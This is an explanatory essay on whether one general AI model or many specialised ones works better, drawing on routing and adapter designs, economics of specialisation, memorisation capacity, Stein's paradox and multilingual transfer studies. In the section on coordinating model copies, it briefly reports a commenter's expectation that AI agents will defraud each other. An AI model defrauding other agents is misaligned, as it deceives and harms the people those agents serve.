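# One general AI model or many specialised ones

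## What counts as one general model or many specialised ones

A general AI model is a single trained network that performs tasks from many unrelated fields. A specialised system is a model or product built for one field or one kind of task. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether two drugs interact, a chess player wants to understand a lost endgame, and a chemist wants a cheaper way to make a compound. One general model could answer all three, or three specialised systems could answer one each. The dispute is over whether the single model has a structural advantage, one that comes from its breadth and would remain if both sides had the same size, data and money.

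For decades there was little to dispute, because each AI system was good at only one thing. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could play nothing else. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* compares it with Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform about 600 tasks, including playing many games, labelling images, chatting and operating a robot. Today's large language models, which generate text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, handle a far wider range of tasks than Gato did. But developers still build specialised systems. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, point out that Google DeepMind offers AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather alongside its general model Gemini, and that Alibaba has separate models for code, mathematics, audio and images.

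It is hard to measure how general a system is. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social network. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the same model looks very general on the first description and very specialised on the last. They settle for counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and concede that this is not fully rigorous. On their count, a network with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers the public only a list of recommendations. Because the count is based on what users see, a product could score high by sending each request to a different specialised model.

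### A chat product and its vocabulary

A company could train one large language model, make three copies, and train one copy further on medical texts, one on annotated chess games, and one on chemistry papers. A component called a router would send each question to one of these models, and the user would see a single text box. Small systems of this kind exist. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes one in which a base model of 7 to 9 billion parameters routes each question to one of several specialists built on top of it, all on a single graphics card.

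Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts and that hold its knowledge. Many people call them weights, although the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress and the public, treats weights as only one kind of parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek presents in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters.

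Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, and it produces a base model. During this stage, the network usually learns to predict text from many sources. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for its larger model.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. The company in the example makes its medical, chess and chemistry models this way. USCC notes that the most downloaded model on the sharing platform Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance had fine-tuned from one of Alibaba's base models.

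Distillation usually means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student learns more efficiently than it would from raw data but usually ends up weaker than the teacher. Developers can also train one student on several teachers, which merges separately trained models into one.

Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to a model's input before it answers, without changing its parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, gives error rates with web browsing on and off, because a model that can look up a fact may not have stored it in its parameters.

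Inference cost is what the operator pays to run a trained model each time it produces an answer. It depends largely on how many parameters the model uses in the calculation. DeepSeek's larger model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token because it is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each piece of input through only a few of its many parallel parts.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek's larger model, that gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, for pre-training. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

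### Four levels at which to count

Is the chat product one model or three? It depends on whether one counts training runs, sets of parameters, running copies or products.

The product is close to a single model if we count training runs. The company carried out one long pre-training run and three short fine-tuning runs, and nearly all of the three models' knowledge of language and the world comes from the pre-training they share. DeepSeek starts with one base model and trains separate experts from it in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, each with its own data and rewards. It then distils all of these experts into one general model, which is the version people can download.

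A single model described as "trained on everything" may be partly the product of many separate, specialised efforts. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that developers have used up most of the open web and now add skills piecemeal. They find or generate data to improve a model in a niche of healthcare or finance, and they build simulated environments where it can practise using a web browser.

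Counting sets of parameters gives a different result. Three fully fine-tuned copies are three sets, but the count would be less clear if the company had used adapters instead. A layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers, W. An adapter leaves W unchanged and holds all of the specialisation in two thin tables, A and B, which add a correction so that the output becomes xW + xAB. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An A with 16 columns and a B with 16 rows together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many.

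Specialists therefore take very little extra memory to keep. In the serving systems that *MoLoRA* (2026) sets out to improve, one base model stays in memory and each request goes to one of many adapters. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) reports ten tasks running on one base model, and the adapter for one of them is about 0.02% of the base's size. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describes thousands of adapters on a single base. Apple has used the method on its own devices since 2024, and Willison (2024) called it the most interesting part of the company's announcement. Such a deployment can count as one model or as thousands, depending on whether one counts W or the pairs of A and B.

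A single model almost always runs as many copies. A trained model is a file, which the operator loads onto as many machines as demand requires. At a busy hour, the medical model might run as hundreds of copies with identical parameters, each handling only its own conversations. The copies mostly do not exchange information, so what one doctor types does not reach the copy that serves the next doctor unless the product stores it and passes it on. Similarly, a document that the system retrieves for one conversation informs only that conversation, while a fact in the parameters is available to every copy.

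At the level of the product, the example again counts as one, but this count is the least informative about the underlying models. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, OpenAI called it "a unified system". It consisted of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, a router between them, and smaller versions that took over when a user reached the usage limit. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to merge these capabilities into one model. A year later it announced that the same model now powered both quick answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, which meant that one set of parameters had replaced two behind the same text box.

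The merger is not complete. ChatGPT's menu now offers "GPT-6", but OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that GPT-6 Sol answers at every thinking level except the top one, which uses GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adds that quick answers on the Plus and Pro plans do not switch to a higher level automatically, so users do some of the switching that the router did in 2025. Engadget's *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* reports that people on the free plan get Luna, a less capable version than Sol. The Decoder, a news site, found that many people miss such differences because they assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT".

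Kerry and Mishra see a similar arrangement across whole businesses, where a generative model is the front end and specialised systems behind it do much of the work. But they also report that generative models are taking over jobs, such as classification, that once required a separate model.

### The arguments for a single model

A model that holds knowledge of distant fields in the same parameters can connect them. If it holds both pharmacology and synthetic chemistry, for example, it might connect a reaction from one with a problem in the other, even when nobody has thought to ask a specialist in each. Maginative's *Potential Over-Specialized AI Models* describes the opposite condition as "AI islands", systems that excel in their own domains but cannot apply what they know anywhere else. The argument is about sets of parameters, and it applies less strongly to the chat product than to systems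 that share no training, because the product's medical model still has whatever chemistry the base model learned and lacks only what the chemistry model learned in fine-tuning.

Human professions look like strong evidence that any capable system should divide knowledge among specialists. Defenders of the general model reply that people specialise because of human limits, such as short memories and short lives. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on why economies exist, lists several such limits: people cannot share their internal states, learning takes them a lot of time and resources, and they lose much of what they know when they pass it on. A network can train on trillions of tokens, and an operator can copy the result exactly. If such limits are the only reason for professions, the human example is weak evidence about machines.

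A single large model may contain specialised parts, either because its developers designed it that way, as in a mixture of experts, or because the parts formed during training on varied data without anyone intending it. Such a model would get the benefits of a division of labour without needing separate systems. The choice between one model and many would then partly be a choice between drawing the boundary around the whole network and drawing it around each part.

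Costs favour building one large model, because a developer pays the large expense of pre-training once and can spread it over every field where the model is useful. Three companies that each train a network from scratch, for medicine, chess and chemistry, may each have to pay to teach it English. With one model, users also do not have to find the right system for every question. However, training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it grows with the square of model size if developers increase both in proportion. Eric Drexler, a long-standing advocate of many specialised services, estimates in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that the budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models of 50 billion.

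### Size and date

A general model that beats a specialised one is often also larger, newer or made by a richer company. Any of these differences could explain the result, so the result alone doesn't show that the model's breadth made it better.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show how much a model's size alone can affect its accuracy. The company tested three of its reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The full model answered 55% correctly, the mini version 22% and the still smaller nano version 11%. All three are general models released on the same day, so neither breadth nor release date obviously explains the gap. Some of it could be because the mini version seems to have declined to answer about half of the questions. But its predecessor, o4-mini, attempted almost all of them and still got only 24% right, which suggests that small models hold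 fewer facts. Release date made hardly any difference on this test, as o3, the large model that GPT-5 replaced, scored 54%.

On other tests, a model's release date matters more. DeepSeek released a smaller model alongside its large one, with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. In the company's internal evaluations, the base version of this smaller model beat the base version of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, on a majority of benchmarks, despite using fewer active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the finished small model still trails the large one on tests of knowledge. A general model from this year might therefore beat a medical model from two years ago for reasons unrelated to its training in other subjects, such as chess or chemistry.

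A clean test would compare two models on a single field, one trained only on that field and the other on many, with both the same size and trained at the same time with the same compute. Few comparisons between commercial products are this well controlled, and the bias can favour either side. A specialised product may have retrieval from a private library that its general rival lacks. It may also be a fine-tuned general model, like all three in the chat product, so its score on medical questions comes partly from broad pre-training and partly from the medical texts.

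## Why people specialise, and which of the reasons apply to a machine

Human work has the longest record of the choice between breadth and specialisation, and it has mostly moved towards specialisation. European cities of the sixteenth century had perhaps a few hundred occupations, whereas by the early 1990s the telephone directory of even a small American city listed thousands of specialised services. Probably no more than 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, but by about 1990 the share in the United States had passed 75%. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) gives these figures and a model of what caused the change. The model treats the gain from specialising separately from its cost, so we can ask whether each would apply to a network.

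### What limits specialisation

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. The economists Becker and Murphy, who published their model in 1992, think that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit. Smith's example was a pin factory, where different workers drew out the wire, straightened it and cut it. Becker and Murphy ask why the several pin factories of Smith's England did not merge and divide the work more finely. If merging would have added more in coordination costs than it gained, then coordination was the limit.

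In the model, making a product requires many tasks, and a shortfall in any one of them limits the whole output. All workers start out identical, like copies of one base model. A team of n workers divides the tasks equally, and each worker splits a fixed amount of time between learning the skills for their tasks and doing them. Someone with fewer tasks can learn each one more thoroughly, as a full-time surgeon does, so output per worker rises with n. It also rises with H, the general knowledge available, so output per worker before costs is written as B(H, n).

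Larger teams also lose more. Members shirk when their own share of the output is small, they hold one another up for a better deal, and messages between them go wrong. This costs each worker C(n), which leaves a net output per worker of

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Adding members to a specialised group is worthwhile until one more member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit. This happens when Bₙ = Cₙ, where B is the benefit, C is the cost, and the subscript means the rate of change as the number of members, n, grows.

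Suppose, using invented numbers, that each worker in a team of n produces B = 10√n and bears a coordination cost of C = n. A worker alone nets 9. The best team size is 25, where each member nets 25, and in a team of 100 the coordination cost cancels the whole gain. If that cost halves to n/2, the best size rises to 100, and each worker nets 50. Doubling B instead, as greater general knowledge might, also raises the best size to 100. Becker and Murphy attribute most of the historical growth in specialisation to greater knowledge and cheaper coordination.

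One of their examples resembles the problem a router solves for a chat product. Most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to see several specialists to find out. Liver diseases and cancer have specialists because detecting and treating them takes so much knowledge that the extra coordination is worth it.

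### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2008), an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that newcomers to a field must learn what others have discovered before they can build on it. This learning takes longer as the field accumulates results. Newcomers can respond by studying for more years or by learning a smaller part of the field, in which case they need partners. Jones looked for longer study, narrower expertise and more teamwork among inventors.

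His main source was a set of 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Each patent lists its inventors, which gives the team size. The patents do not give ages, so he looked up inventors by name and postcode on a public website of birth dates and found a unique match for 56,281 of them. To measure specialisation, he checked whether inventors who worked alone switched between the patent office's 414 technical classes from one patent to the next. He left out teams here because a specialist can enter a new field by joining people who already know it.

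The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, a rise of 35%. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. The chance that a lone inventor's next patent was in a different class averaged about 54% and fell by roughly 6% of its value each decade. Jones cautions that the inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample, although the trends in team size and specialisation also appear among them.

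Jones concedes that each of these trends could have some other cause, but he puts more weight on their occurring together. If people were studying for longer and the frontier of knowledge had stayed where it was, their expertise should have become broader. Instead they became more specialised, which is hard to explain unless the frontier has moved further away.

Jones also compared fields. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet in 31 of 36 categories the typical inventor first patented at about 29. People in fields with more to learn apparently learn a smaller share of it rather than study for longer. Jones's explanation is that people move into the more rewarding fields until crowding evens out expected income, after which the same amount of education is worthwhile in every field. People in fields with more to learn therefore have to specialise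 more narrowly.

### Ten fields in three heads

Jones builds on these facts with a theory that represents the knowledge behind an application, such as aircraft, as a circle. If each person covers a fraction b of the circle, a team needs 1/b members, rounded up, to cover all of it. For example, if a problem draws on ten fields and one person can master four, b is 0.4 and 1/b is 2.5, so the problem needs three people.

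A team of three people who know four, four and two different fields covers ten fields but only some of the connections between those fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and the members individually know both fields in 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 of them. The team will find a connection in the other 32 pairs only if the right two members happen to discuss it. A model trained on all ten fields would have all 45 pairs in one set of parameters, which is the appeal of the polymath models that the economist Robin Hanson has written about.

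A team could cover more pairs of fields by letting its members' fields overlap, but it would have to be much larger. To cover every pair, each of the ten fields must be combined with the nine others. A person who knows four fields can combine each one with only three others, so at least three people must know each field. If each of the ten fields needs three people and each person knows four fields, the team needs at least eight people. Eight people form 28 pairs of colleagues, and every pair may need to talk.

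The gap widens as knowledge grows. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs. If 25 people know four fields each, there are only 150 pairs in which one person knows both fields, or about 3% of the total, compared with 29% for the team of three. But this arithmetic treats every pair as equally valuable, and many pairs may have no useful connection. Storing two fields in one network also doesn't guarantee that the network will connect them.

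### Copies instead of colleagues

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that certain economic institutions exist to get around specific human limits. Prices exist because information about what people want and can produce is scattered. Contracts exist because nobody can verify a commitment directly. People also have to divide up work because human ability is scarce, and someone using their brain for law cannot use it for medicine at the same time. An AI that can copy itself may have none of these problems. The post claims that when one copy masters contract law, the others can receive the relevant weights as easily as a file. It then asks why such systems would stay separate enough to need trade.

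The post criticises economists, but Becker and Murphy's model leads to much the same conclusion if we change its assumption about learning. In the model, workers with fewer tasks produce more because learning takes up their own time. If a developer instead pays for the learning once and every copy starts with the result, a copy works equally well whether it does one task or all of them. The benefit per team member, B, then no longer rises with team size, n. Becker and Murphy mention in passing that if B does not depend on n and coordination still reduces output, the efficient team has one member.

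The claim about sharing weights is weaker. Copying a whole model is easy, but moving a single skill from one model to another is straightforward only when the two share a base, as with adapters. One commenter under the post compares this to software, where programmers can copy a function from another project but still have to make it fit and decide whether to trust it. Another suggests that if copies learned on the job by changing their own weights, they would grow different from each other and might no longer be able to exchange what they had learned. An operator could still duplicate the most experienced copy, but could not easily combine it with the others.

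The post also draws on Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two mathematical ideals of a universal intelligence. Its author takes from them the idea that one mind can absorb many others and be almost as good as each of them at any task, but admits that such models are highly idealised.

Séb Krier (2025), whose remarks prompted the post, disagrees because real systems have budgets. He describes himself as a huge fan of multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs work together. He thinks the idea of a "single genius model" overlooks that inference costs and context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once) are finite. He also thinks people overrate individual intelligence, when most innovations come from cooperation and from competition in markets. He grants that smarter agents are better and calls his own thoughts "half-baked".

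The history of innovation offers little evidence about machines, because nobody has ever had copyable minds to compare with human groups. Competition may still matter for machines. Rival attempts at a problem help most when they differ, and copies of a model with identical parameters may repeat one another's mistakes.

Commenters argued at more length about finite context. One said that a model does useful work only after someone has given it the context for a particular job, so copies with different contexts are already specialised. Someone defending the post replied that copies can send each other summaries, and that the knowledge peculiar to one job is probably small, consisting mostly of who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. They added that people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years. The other side guessed that important new contexts will always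 grow at least as fast as a network's capacity to learn them, but neither side offered measurements.

Another commenter thought that private information, such as a company's internal documents or what a user has told one copy, might bring back the world of many separate agents that the post rejects. Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about human economies in 1945, when he wrote, in a passage that Becker and Murphy quote, of "the utilization of knowledge which is not given to anyone in its totality". Copying a model does not help with facts that their owner will not share. If a hospital may not pass its records to a competitor, that rule applies whether a doctor or a model reads them.

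### How much a network can store

A network that covers every field also needs enough parameters to store what it learns. Researchers have measured how much a network stores per parameter, and the amount is small.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks from scratch on invented biographies. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. The employer determined the city of work. Because the facts are random, one can calculate that each biography holds about 47 bits of information, leaving aside the name. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. After enough training, networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so each biography took up roughly 23 parameters. The networks could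 also use these facts to answer questions, not just reproduce the text.

"Enough training" meant that each fact appeared about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to 1 bit. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut the amount of useful knowledge the networks stored by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures and by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Labelling the useful text, much as a web domain identifies Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2.

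A model is therefore most likely to fail to store facts that are rare in a large mixture of text, such as the side effects of a seldom-used drug. A specialised medical model has an advantage because its developer can repeat those facts many times, although the developer of a general model can also repeat or label them. Text from other useful fields is also not the same as junk.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher capacity by another method. They trained small networks on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much more compactly the trained network could encode the same data. The saving stopped growing once the data exceeded the network's capacity. That capacity was about 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit parameters and 3.8 for 32-bit ones, so doubling the file size increased capacity by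 less than a tenth. The networks had at most 6.9 million parameters, so applying the result to a model with a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000.

The figure also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach with random labels and gets about 0.78 bits per parameter. The table applies each figure to a network with 1 trillion parameters.

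| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | about 98 GB |
| Biographies, 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 | 125 GB |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 GB |
| Random sequences, Morris and colleagues | about 3.6 | 450 GB |

At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks, at about 20.5 billion words together, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a trillion parameters would have room for more than 140 times as much.

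Other collections of facts could fill the same network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on which facts one counts and how often they appear in training.

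Any network of this kind can store only part of what it is trained on. DeepSeek's larger model would hold 3.2 trillion bits at the same rate, or about a tenth of a bit for each of its 33 trillion training tokens, so it must have lost most of the detail in its training text. A context window holds far less. A million-token window fits roughly 750,000 words, or about one six-thousandth of English Wikipedia.

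### Which human reasons carry over

In both economic accounts, people specialise mainly because each person has to learn from scratch, which copies of a model don't have to do. Jones thought that better teaching might one day outpace the growth of knowledge, but that physiology probably limits how fast people can learn. Copying a file has no such limit. Short careers don't constrain a model either, and it can do two jobs at once if its operator can afford to run enough copies.

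Limited memory is a weaker reason for a machine to specialise than for a person. A large network probably has room for the textbooks of every profession, but perhaps not for every rare fact in each of them. Developers can add parameters, and a mixture-of-experts design limits the extra computation needed to run the model. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, networks with 32 experts used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and their capacity to store knowledge fell by no more than a factor of 1.3.

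Copies of a model that work towards the same goal are easier to coordinate than people in one respect, because they have no reason to shirk or to bargain for a larger share. But if two companies run the same model, their copies may pursue opposing interests, and one commenter under the post expects AI agents to defraud each other. Even among copies that cooperate, every message takes up context, and experiments are needed to measure how much this hinders them. Easier coordination does not automatically favour a single model, because by Becker and Murphy's logic it would lead to more specialisation if there were still a gain from specialising.

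Private information and finite context are still reasons to divide work among copies of a model, because each copy can use only information that its operator may show it and that fits in its context window. But the copies do not need different parameters. A hundred hospitals could each run the same general model with their own records in its context. The reasons people specialise would favour separately trained models only under further conditions, for example if models learned on the job in a way that made copies drift apart, or if the facts worth storing outgrew any single network that people could afford to run.

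## Training one model on many fields

When one network learns medicine, chess and chemistry, training on all three subjects adjusts the same parameters. This can cause transfer, where training on one field improves performance in another, or interference, where it makes performance in the other worse. A statistical result from the 1950s suggests that pooling fields can help even when they have nothing in common.

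### Stein's paradox

Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of several unrelated quantities, such as a drug's half-life, the average length of a chess game and the boiling point of a solvent. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that, with three or more quantities, a method that adjusts every estimate using all the measurements has a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity by its own measurement alone, whatever the true values are.

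Stein and Willard James later published a simple formula for doing this. Call the d measurements x₁ to x_d, and suppose each has normally distributed error with a variance of 1. The James–Stein estimator multiplies them all by the same factor:

estimate of quantity i = (1 − (d − 2) / ‖x‖²) × xᵢ

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. The factor usually shrinks the estimates towards zero, and shrinks them more when the measurements are small enough to be mostly noise.

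Suppose ten quantities all have a true value of zero. If the statistician estimates them separately, each estimate has an expected squared error of 1, for a total of 10. With the James–Stein estimator, the expected total is 10 − 8² × (the average of 1/‖x‖²). That average is 1/8 when all the true values are zero, so the total is 10 − 64/8 = 2.

The improvement is largest when all ten true values are zero. If they were all 10, the total error would fall only from 10 to about 9.94. The guarantee covers only the total, so an individual estimate can get worse. If nine true values are 0 and the tenth is 5, the expected total error falls to about 8.0, but the error on the tenth rises from 1 to about 2.7 because the formula pulls it towards zero with the others. Similarly, a general model could improve on average while getting worse at a field that is unlike the rest.

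El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the paradox may help explain why models trained on all sorts of data do so well. Their clearest example is a recommendation system, which predicts one user's tastes better if it also learns from similar users. But they object that the argument leaves out computation, and a joint estimator may need far more of it than separate ones. Pooling also lets anyone who corrupts one dataset damage the estimates for all of them.

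They overstate the paradox by applying it to all separate estimators. A specialist who always guesses zero makes no error when the truth is zero, so no joint method can do better in that case. Good prior knowledge of a field can therefore be more useful than data from other fields.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, seems to be a reason to prefer specialised models. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if we average over every possible problem. Suppose a yes-or-no diagnosis depends on ten yes-or-no symptoms. There are 1,024 combinations of symptoms, and a learner who knows the diagnosis for 1,000 of them has to guess the other 24. If every possible assignment of diagnoses is equally likely, the known ones give no information about the unknown ones, and every method gets 12 right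 on average.

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to support small models that cover a single field. It proposes that a model of fixed capacity performs better in its own field if it covers few others, and that its advantage over a broader model grows with the number of fields the broader model covers.

The theorem leaves open whether anything a network learns from chemistry is useful in medicine, because it averages over all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern to learn. Over that average, a specialist would also do no better than chance. Real patients with similar symptoms often have the same disease, so some methods predict unseen cases better than others. The proposal assumes that fields are "sufficiently independent", which is the point in dispute.

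### How speech and text came to help each other

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran more than 250 experiments to see what happens when one network learns from different kinds of data. Their models had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. The researchers used seven kinds of data: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted all of it into tokens so that one network could predict it. Each image became 1,024 tokens.

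They started from an existing formula for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its data, after training on one kind of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and researchers fit the other constants to the results of training runs. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, they added an interaction term:

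L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − C + A′/N^α′ + B′/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^β′

C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms are the penalty for learning them together. The joint model does better than separate models when C is larger than this penalty. The penalty shrinks as the model and its data grow, so the formula implies that any pair with a positive C will eventually benefit from joint training. It is therefore important to check this prediction on a large model.

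For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching this point with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained models of 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, text or both. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on both crossed the threshold, as predicted. This is good evidence for the formula, although it covers only one pair. The loss is also an average over speech and text, so in principle performance on one of them could still have got worse.

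The smaller joint models often improved on one kind of data at a time. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, performance on speech stopped improving for about 15,000 training steps. Such pauses became rarer as models grew, which fits the idea that small networks lack the capacity to improve at everything at once. The threshold for speech and text is no longer high, since DeepSeek's larger model, for example, uses 49 billion parameters for each token.

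### The cost of another language

Languages are a convenient test because developers can add them one at a time. Adding languages to a model of fixed size often makes it worse at each of them, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how this effect changes with scale. It includes 774 training runs, models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and text in more than 400 languages.

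To see which languages help each other, they compared models trained on two languages in equal parts with models trained on one. The transfer score is

score = (2d − s) / d

where d is 42 billion tokens of training in one language, and s is the number of tokens the two-language model needs to predict that language equally well. If the second language makes no difference, the two-language model needs twice as many tokens, 84 billion, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

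The resulting table covers 38 languages in both directions, or 1,444 entries, but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. In these 2-billion-parameter models, the languages interfered with each other on average, with a mean score of −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. But close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another did not predict how much help it got in return.

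They also fitted a formula for the loss in each language when a model learns K languages in equal amounts:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

Here D is the number of tokens per language. The fitted value of φ was 0.11, so a model needs more parameters to cover more languages. The fitted value of ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less data of its own as more are added. Data in one language can therefore partly replace data in another.

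To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language then gets 32% fewer tokens. The table uses these figures to compare one large model with four smaller ones that each cover a quarter of the languages, with the values for one smaller model set to 1.

| | Training compute | Parameters to store | Parameters per request |
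|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all the languages | 3.84 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Four models for a quarter each | 4 | 4 | 1 |

At equal quality, the two options cost almost the same to train. The single model needs about a third as much storage, but every request runs through 40% more parameters. But the formula treats all languages alike, so four models that each covered a group of related languages might do better than it predicts.

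A developer who needs only one language can fine-tune a multilingual model or train a new one from scratch. In tests with 2-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues do not know why. Starting from a multilingual model was evidently most useful when the developer could do only a limited amount of training in the target language.

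### What causes the interference

If languages interfere because a model runs out of capacity, a large enough model should solve the problem. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity required could, in principle, be small for embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents pieces of text. The capacity has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 20 languages to 400 would roughly double it. But the paper also finds interference in real embeddings, so training does not necessarily produce such an efficient arrangement.

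Poor data could be another cause. *ÜberWeb* (2026), by DatologyAI, a company that cleans and selects training data, attributes interference to low-quality text. The company trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. When it improved only the English text, scores in the other language rose in 12 of the 13 cases, by 3.9% on average. Improving the other language's text also raised English scores in 12 cases, by 1.2% on average.

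This is good evidence of transfer, because test scores in one language improved when only the other language's text changed. It is weaker evidence that better data removes interference, because the experiments compare two-language models only with each other, not with models trained on one language. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. The largest gain, 16.9%, came from preparing each language's data separately, so the general model still benefited from specialised work.

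The similarity of the languages matters too. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes sentence-embedding models trained on progressively more groups of languages. Models usually did best on exactly the languages they had trained on. The paper concludes that languages without shared features only interfere with one another, and suggests using mixtures of experts or sharing some parameters only within a language family.

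In fine-tuning, the effect of broader training data seems to depend mostly on the model's size. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models from the Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics and on calling software functions. Adding languages generally helped or did no harm. The one clear exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which got slightly worse at calling functions after the first four or five languages, while models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters did not.

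### Equal budgets or equal data

Experiments outside language can seem to contradict each other because they hold different things constant. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026) studied networks that predict how fluids flow. With model size and compute fixed, models trained on a single dataset performed best on that dataset. The model trained on all the datasets had to divide the same number of training steps among them, so the test doesn't separate the effect of sharing parameters from the effect of less training on each dataset.

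*Vintix II* (2026) compared a model trained on ten fields of control tasks, such as operating a simulated robot arm, with single-field models of the same size. Each single-field model got as much data on its field as the ten-field model did. The ten-field model matched or beat the specialists almost everywhere. On robot-arm tasks outside its training data, it scored 0.69 in one test setting, compared with 0.46 for the specialist. But because it trained on the data from all ten fields, its total training was much longer than any one specialist's.

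Both results could hold for the same kind of model. A company with a fixed budget and one product may do best to spend it all on that product's field. A company that would otherwise build ten specialists can put their combined budget into one model, and *Vintix II* suggests that it may lose little or nothing by doing so. In the fluid study, larger models or more compute mostly closed the gap with the specialists, although some of these scaled-up models did worse on kinds of flow that were new to them.

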